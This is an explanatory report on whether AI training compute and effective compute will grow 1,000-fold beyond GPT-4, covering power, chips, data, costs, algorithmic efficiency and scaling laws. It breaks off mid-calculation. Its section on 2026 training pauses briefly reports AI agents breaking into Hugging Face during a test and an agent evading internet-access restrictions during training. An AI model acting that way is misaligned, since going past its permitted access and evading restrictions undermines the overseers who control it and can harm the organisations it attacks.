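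Images and video could add about as much training data as text provides. Epoch estimated that the internet holds roughly ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video, and that an efficient model could represent each image or second with about 22 tokens, for a total of around 400 trillion tokens. It is less clear how much a model learns about language, mathematics or programming from video.

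Developers can also have models write new training data. This works best for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programs with tests or calculations with known results, because developers can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI estimated that producing all of a model's data this way would roughly double the compute needed to train it. Training on too much machine-written text can also make models worse, a problem known as model collapse.

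In its more recent report, Epoch is somewhat more confident about synthetic data, because reasoning models have shown that it is useful, and expects public human text to be sufficient until at least 2027. A shortage of text could still make a 1,000-fold run less effective than the formula predicts, since a model may learn less from repeated or synthetic tokens than from new ones.

### Moving data between chips

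No single chip can train a frontier model. Developers split the training data into batches and divide each batch among thousands of chips. The chips then combine their results and update the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens improve each update very little. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a figure that outsiders have suggested for GPT-4. At that size, training on 265 trillion tokens takes about 4.4 million updates, which must be done one after another.

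Each update to a model's parameters has a minimum duration, however many chips a developer adds, because the chips have to process the model's layers in order. For every layer, the chips perform several matrix multiplications in sequence, first to process the data and then to calculate the corrections, and they exchange results after each multiplication. Epoch estimated the total delay per layer for each batch at about 110 microseconds within one server of eight chips and about 400 microseconds across many servers.

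Epoch calculated that a delay of 120 microseconds would limit a nine-month run to a model with 700 trillion parameters. In its calculation, the minimum duration grows with the number of parameters to the power of 4/3, because larger models have more layers and train on more batches. The minimum for a model with 13 trillion parameters would therefore be less than two days, or about five days with a delay of 400 microseconds. A 1,000-fold run lasting 100 days would be far longer than either minimum.

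Training across distant sites is harder. Epoch estimated that in data centres linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, signals would take 0.11 seconds per update, or less than six days over 4.4 million updates. But the sites also have to exchange corrections for all the parameters at each update. With 13 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, this would take one high-end 2024 network switch about four seconds per update, or more than 200 days in total. Eight switches on each link would reduce the total, including signal delays, to about a month. Much more network equipment would be needed to avoid leaving chips idle, but Epoch expected its cost to be modest compared with that of the chips.

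### Money

Suleyman's doubts about a $10 billion training run were inconsistent with his 1,000-fold forecast, since his own figures for chip improvement implied that a 1,000-fold run would cost at least $11 billion. Chips have improved more slowly than he assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, or 3.3 in three years, while his figures implied a factor of four to nine. At the slower rate, and again assuming that a frontier run cost $100 million in 2023, the 1,000-fold run would have cost about $30 billion in September 2026.

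Estimating from data centre costs gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The 7.6 to 11 GW needed for a 100-day run would cost roughly $290 billion to $350 billion up front. The upper figure uses New Carlisle's construction cost. If the equipment lasts five years, 100 days of use would cost $16 billion to $19 billion, or $18 billion to $22 billion with operating costs. A developer that rents its chips would also pay for the owner's profit.

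Another two years of improvement at the same rate would bring the cost down to $8–10 billion by September 2028. Suleyman's doubts about the $10 billion run were therefore more accurate than his forecast of model size. Both a run of that cost and the 1,000-fold model were about five years away.

Current training runs are much cheaper. By the same method, Astra's chips would have cost about $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion for a run of three to six months, not counting earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured trend.

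The largest developers could already pay for a $20 billion run if they gave up much of their other work. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total somewhat overstates what they keep, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

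Investors have also been willing to lend against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme. Lenders supplied $34.5 billion of the debt for TPUs, and Broadcom agreed to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stopped paying. They charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part of the loan and 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, although the unguaranteed part also takes longer to be repaid. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

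That conclusion rests on one company during a boom, and suppliers that wanted to sell more chips provided much of the credit. The big cloud companies have less room to spend than they did. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so they would need borrowing or savings for further growth.

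Training and serving customers compete for the same chips. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. A company that uses seven million H100-equivalents for training for 100 days gives up the income it could have earned by serving customers with them. That lost income may deter companies more than the direct cost does.

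### The forecast for 2030

Epoch AI examined most of these limits in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) and calculated the largest training run each would permit by the end of the decade. It did not try to predict whether companies would pay for such a run.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | New Carlisle has passed 1 GW |
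| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | OpenAI went from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Computing power sold has grown about 2.5 times a year |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Synthetic data has become more useful |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | The largest known run is still thousands of times smaller |
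| *All limits together* | about 2 × 10²⁹ | Epoch's later report expects about 10²⁹ |

Epoch expected power to become a constraint first, followed by chips. Its overall figure is nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. A run of that size would need about 6 GW, less than the 7.6 to 11 GW calculated above for a run a tenth as large. Epoch's power estimate is lower because it assumed that chips in 2030 would be four times more efficient, developers would train in 8 bits and runs would last about seven months.

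The forecast has been accurate so far. It assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, which gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by August 2026. Astra, released a month later, took an estimated 7 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Epoch also assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. Together these imply that total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year, and the actual factor has been about 2.5.

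Epoch's assumption that the leading developer could put about 26% of the world's AI chips into a single run now looks too generous. Epoch expected the developer to own about a third of the chips and use 80% of those for training. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, and Astra's run took up at most about 2% of the world's chips. At 2%, Epoch's central estimate for the chip limit falls from 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 7 × 10²⁸. That is below its overall forecast but still three times what a 1,000-fold run requires.

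### The training pauses of 2026

Developers may also slow down deliberately, which Epoch's forecast did not consider. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

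OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents evaded restrictions on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that OpenAI had resumed at least some work on its leading models, but it could have done most of the training before the pause. It is unclear whether training has returned to full scale.

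Short pauses have little effect on the date of a 1,000-fold run. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a three-month halt leaves it about a third lower than it would have been and delays the run by three months. The delay could be shorter, because companies keep installing chips during a pause and can use them afterwards. A lasting agreement to limit the size of training runs would delay it far more.

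### When a 1,000-fold run could arrive

The date of a 1,000-fold increase depends on the growth rate and the starting point. The starting point can be either Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or the figure for Astra, 40 times GPT-4's compute, which is more recent but rougher.

| Growth per year | Counting from Grok 4 (July 2025) | Counting from Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | November 2027 | September 2028 |
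| 4 times | March 2028 | January 2029 |
| 2.5 times | August 2029 | March 2030 |

The dates based on Grok 4 are probably too early. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, at least twice the highest 16-bit estimate for Astra. Growth of four to five times a year still looks possible for the next two years, because OpenAI and Anthropic can keep increasing their share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer do so, growth of 2.5 times a year is more plausible. On these assumptions, the 1,000-fold run will most likely happen between the middle of 2028 and early 2029.

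Planned construction fits those dates. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Meta's Hyperion, which should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Meta then used the whole site for one training run with 16-bit arithmetic, the run would reach 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP after about 190 days, in July 2028. With 8-bit arithmetic, it could finish in April. Two large sites working together could reach that total sooner, but a construction delay, or using half the chips for customers, would push the date into 2029.

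## Better methods and the growth of effective compute

The 2028 and 2029 dates for a 1,000-fold run are based only on the number of physical operations. With better methods, a much smaller run may produce a model as good as one from a 1,000-fold run using GPT-4's methods.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If methods have become ten times more efficient since GPT-4, a run with 40 times GPT-4's training compute has 400 times GPT-4's effective compute.

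Outsiders could calculate a model's training compute exactly if its developer published the details. The efficiency gain is harder to measure because it depends on a comparison with a hypothetical, far larger model built with the older methods.

### Measuring the gain

The simplest way to measure improvement in methods is to choose a level of performance and see how much compute successive models needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential vision model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that the answer depends heavily on the level chosen. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. They might need almost unlimited compute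 to reach a hard one, in which case better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to many models instead of choosing one target. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text, which test how well a model predicts the next word. Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law:

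L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, and E is the part of it that no model can remove. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year, by factors of e^g and e^h. A developer can therefore reach the same loss each year with N smaller by a factor of e^g and D smaller by a factor of e^h. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

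"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which most people round to three. Suleyman cites the same rate in his 2026 essay.

The formula treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, which is clearly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate at three times a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

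Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores rather than loss. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing its methods, and b is the quality of those methods. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models in each family in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods was worth as much as multiplying compute by:

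e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama families give yearly efficiency gains of 5x and 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it, and their full range is 1x to 50x.

### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed for a level of capability falls after some model has already reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. It used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each level of the score, it drew a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached that level with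 less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

Followers have advantages over the developer that reaches a capability level first. They know the level is attainable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. MIRI's full analysis gives an example from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

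Individual results from this method can be absurd. At one capability level, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. The first model in the data to reach that level was Grok-3, which used an enormous amount of training compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. One reader suspected that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability, had driven the whole result. MIRI's author removed both, but the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

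| Source | Models covered | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | Loss, first stage of training only | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgement | All stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | Catching up with an earlier model | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

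MIRI's range accompanies its overall estimate of 20 times a year, which also accounts for earlier research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in 2025. For the growth of the frontier, three to ten times a year seems reasonable. The range of 16 to 60 is more useful for estimating how soon others can follow.

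### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would have made methods about a million times more efficient between GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where such large gains come from.

Researchers trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute, and all of them together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Other innovations, which the researchers assessed from published work, contributed less than another factor of ten. The total efficiency gain for small models was therefore less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues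 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Two changes that matter more at larger scales explain most of the difference. The first is the move from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly undemanding loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The second is Chinchilla scaling, which replaced an OpenAI rule that had led developers to put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into data. That mistake has little effect on a small model and more on a large one.

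Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at the compute levels of 2023. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling 3.7, which leaves only about 2.6 for everything else. Epoch AI points out that these numbers are extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, or below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. The study also hardly examines better data, which may be responsible for much of the progress.

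If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small developer gains much less from better methods than the headline rates suggest. It can copy the Transformer as soon as the design is published, but it needs a large run to get most of the benefit. Better data and distillation are more useful to small developers. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B took around 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in under a month at 35% utilisation. A small developer can therefore follow a large one with far less compute, but would find it much harder to overtake it.

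Scale-dependent gains also complicate the idea of effective compute, which multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if the two were independent. If part of the efficiency gain appears only because runs are getting larger, slower growth in physical compute will also slow efficiency gains. But Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

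### The forecasts in effective compute

Suleyman's 2026 forecast of a 1,000-fold increase by the end of 2028 looks realistic if "effective compute" has its usual meaning. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a 1,000-fold increase takes:

ln 1,000 / ln 15 ≈ 2.6 years

Counting from April 2026, that period ends in the autumn of 2028, leaving little margin before the end of the year. The date slips to January 2029 if training compute grows only fourfold a year, but sixfold annual efficiency gains would bring it forward to April 2028. However, Suleyman's essay seems to use the term for physical operations, which would grow only about 80-fold by the end of 2028 at the current trend.

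The 2023 forecast also looks much more accurate when measured in effective compute. The table below multiplies three years of efficiency gains by the training compute of Grok 4 and of Astra, both relative to GPT-4. Grok 4 came out 14 months before the deadline, so its column shows the effective compute a run of that size would have had with the methods of September 2026.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain in three years | With Grok 4's compute (24 times GPT-4) | With Astra's compute (about 40 times) |
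|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24 | 40 |
| 2 times | 8 | 190 | 320 |
| 3 times | 27 | 650 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 216 | 5,200 | 8,600 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |

With Astra's compute, efficiency had to improve by a factor of only 2.9 a year to reach 1,000-fold growth, which is almost exactly the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues and well below later estimates. With Grok 4's compute, efficiency had to improve by a factor of 3.5 a year.

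The capability scores provide another check. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2.65. With k at 0.168, a developer using GPT-4's methods would have needed e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times, GPT-4's compute to reach GPT-5's score. Frontier scores were rising by 0.55 a year, so this multiple would have passed 1,000 before the end of 2025. This check has the same weakness as the sixfold estimate. The highest and lowest values of k from the Llama families give multiples of 190 and 6,300. GPT-5's score also reflects the extra compute it uses when answering, which is not part of training.

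Suleyman was almost certainly forecasting physical compute in 2023, and his other remarks in the 80,000 Hours interview support that reading. He compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 by their "total training FLOPS", which he said differed by a factor of five. He also gave monthly figures for Inflection's H100s so that people could work out what the company would be able to train, and urged Google DeepMind to publish the FLOP used for its Gemini model. He treated efficiency separately, as something that had made small models much cheaper to run but not to train, so he would hardly have relied on it for most of a 1,000-fold increase.

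So he was wrong about the quantity he was describing, by a factor of about 25 compared with Astra or about 40 compared with Grok 4. But his warning was about what the models would be able to do, and effective compute is a better guide to that. By that measure, he was probably about right or too cautious.

### How GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

AI models can improve without using more training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but very likely took less compute to train. Transformer reports that each earlier GPT was about 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

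Evidence from GPT-4.5 suggests that larger training runs were still improving models when OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve them. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute in the first stage of training, scored at least as well as this trend predicted.

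That first stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, it then learns to carry out tasks and follow instructions. Most developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute could then improve a model at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten.

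It illustrates the saving with rough costs:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required training tasks it did not yet have and many more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

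The final training run uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

The saving was also temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, after which further increases would be expensive. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra as its largest run so far, which supports that prediction.

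### What a single figure leaves out

For most of the period since GPT-4, the best models were not the ones with the most training compute, so anyone tracking only compute would have overlooked many of them. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year over the same period.

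Reasoning models also improve when they use more compute to answer. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* describes a chart that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in which scores on a difficult test rose with either more training or more time to think. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built poker programs, reportedly said that letting one of those programs think for 20 seconds a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, and few tasks gain as much from extra thinking time, but a model's ability now depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend.

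MIRI's full analysis compares models at their highest reasoning setting and counts only training compute, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, but it costs more to use because its price per token is similar and it writes many more tokens per answer. MIRI does not consider this a serious problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. It cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, an amount that would deter few attackers.

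When a developer uses distillation, with a large model writing training data for a small one, the published compute figure normally covers only the small model. DistilBERT's 3% leaves out the compute that Google had already used to train its teacher, BERT. Including the teacher's compute would better reflect the total needed to produce the first such model, but it would overstate what the next developer needs, since the teacher already exists.

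## What 1,000 times more compute buys in capability

Training a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would produce a better model even if the developer changed nothing about its methods. Loss, or prediction error, is the measure that improves most steadily with compute, so developers can forecast it with a formula.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted to measure progress in methods:

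L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because most sentences can continue in many ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms add up to the *reducible loss*, the only part that more compute can remove.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute C has to divide it between parameters and data. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens is C/(6N), and the reducible loss becomes:

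A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, because it leaves less compute for data. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which means:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best balance, then, the two terms stay in a fixed ratio and shrink at the same rate as compute grows. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates require αa = β(1−a), or a = β/(α+β). Putting this back into either term gives the result:

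reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent depends on the fitted constants, of which there are two sets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again.

| Fit | α | β | Exponent of C | Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
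| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | −0.155 | 70% | 34% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | −0.178 | 66% | 29% |

The second fit is more credible. The software that produced the original constants stopped before finding the best ones, as one of the lead authors has since confirmed. The original constants also imply about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla and the one its other two methods supported.

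For a model trained with GPT-4's compute, the new constants predict a loss of 1.90, of which only 0.083 is reducible. Increasing compute 1,000-fold lowers the predicted loss by about 3%, to 1.84, compared with a 5% reduction under the original constants. Under the new constants, the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.0% to 15.9%.

These figures are a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in their fixed-budget experiments, about 1/7,000 of GPT-4's training compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice on balancing parameters and data holds up well. Forecasts of the loss itself are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in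 the original data and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions were poor, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

The calculation also assumes that the developer has enough data. If the developer ran out of text and used all the extra compute to add parameters, the data term would not shrink, and 53% of the reducible loss would remain instead of 29%. Many developers deliberately train small models on extra data, which makes them cheaper to run than larger models of similar ability, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

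### From loss to tasks

A fall in loss as small as 3% can go with a large gain in ability. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss should be about 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

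Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Only a few tokens in a long calculation determine whether the answer is right. A model could become much better at predicting those few while its average loss barely changes, so a developer cannot use the scaling law to predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do.

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and accuracy then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted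 either jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring produced the jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting a ten-token answer fully correct is p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, that chance goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers will therefore show scores near zero for a long time and then a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

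This explains the jumps, but they still matter in practice, because a user who needs a working program gets no benefit from one that is 90% correct. The dispute matters mainly for forecasting, because researchers can measure the underlying gradual improvement before the jump comes.

Forecasts of this kind have had some success. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the model's performance on a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. David Owen of Epoch AI tested such forecasts more broadly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts were off by 6 percentage points for the average score on a group of hard BIG-Bench tasks, but by 18 points for individual tasks. A developer planning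 a 1,000-fold run could therefore make a reasonable guess at the model's general level, but would find it much harder to predict whether the model could do a particular task, including a dangerous one.

### The record from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures that general level. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, much as Ho and colleagues did for their capability scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a more concrete measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

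| Model | Released | ECI | METR's 50% time horizon | Training compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes | 1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 3 hours | undisclosed, probably under 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about a working week | roughly 33 to 66 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | no published figure found | undisclosed |

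The record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat even the trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is a single data point.

In the same month, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method gives better-founded uncertainty ranges and lets Epoch state how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Astra is 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, so the older figures in the table remain roughly comparable.

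The index is less reliable at the top of the scale. It uses S-shaped curves, on which no finite level of ability corresponds to a perfect score, so Epoch has to replace 100% with something slightly lower. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on the replacement value. This affects frontier models most because they get the most perfect scores.

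A single overall score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, three points below its November score. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

METR's measure has run into a different limit. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few tasks of that length. Long tasks are expensive to test because someone has to pay skilled people to do them first. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented updated results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI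 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer, more open-ended ones, with estimates of how long people would take.

The working-week figure for Astra comes from that update, as reported in the press and summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum discussion of METR's earlier data, had found the same rate, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4. Suleyman's 1,000-fold forecast would have been fairly close if it had been about task length.

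### How much of the gain came from compute

Training compute grew far less than task length over the same period, by a factor of about 40 if Astra is the comparison. Ho and colleagues' estimate of what compute buys when methods stay the same makes it possible to divide up the gain roughly. GPT-5 scored 1.05 higher than GPT-4 on their scale and 24 points higher on the ECI, so one unit on their scale is worth about 23 ECI points. With their figure of 0.168 for the effect of compute, a tenfold increase adds:

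0.168 × ln 10 × 23 ≈ 9 ECI points

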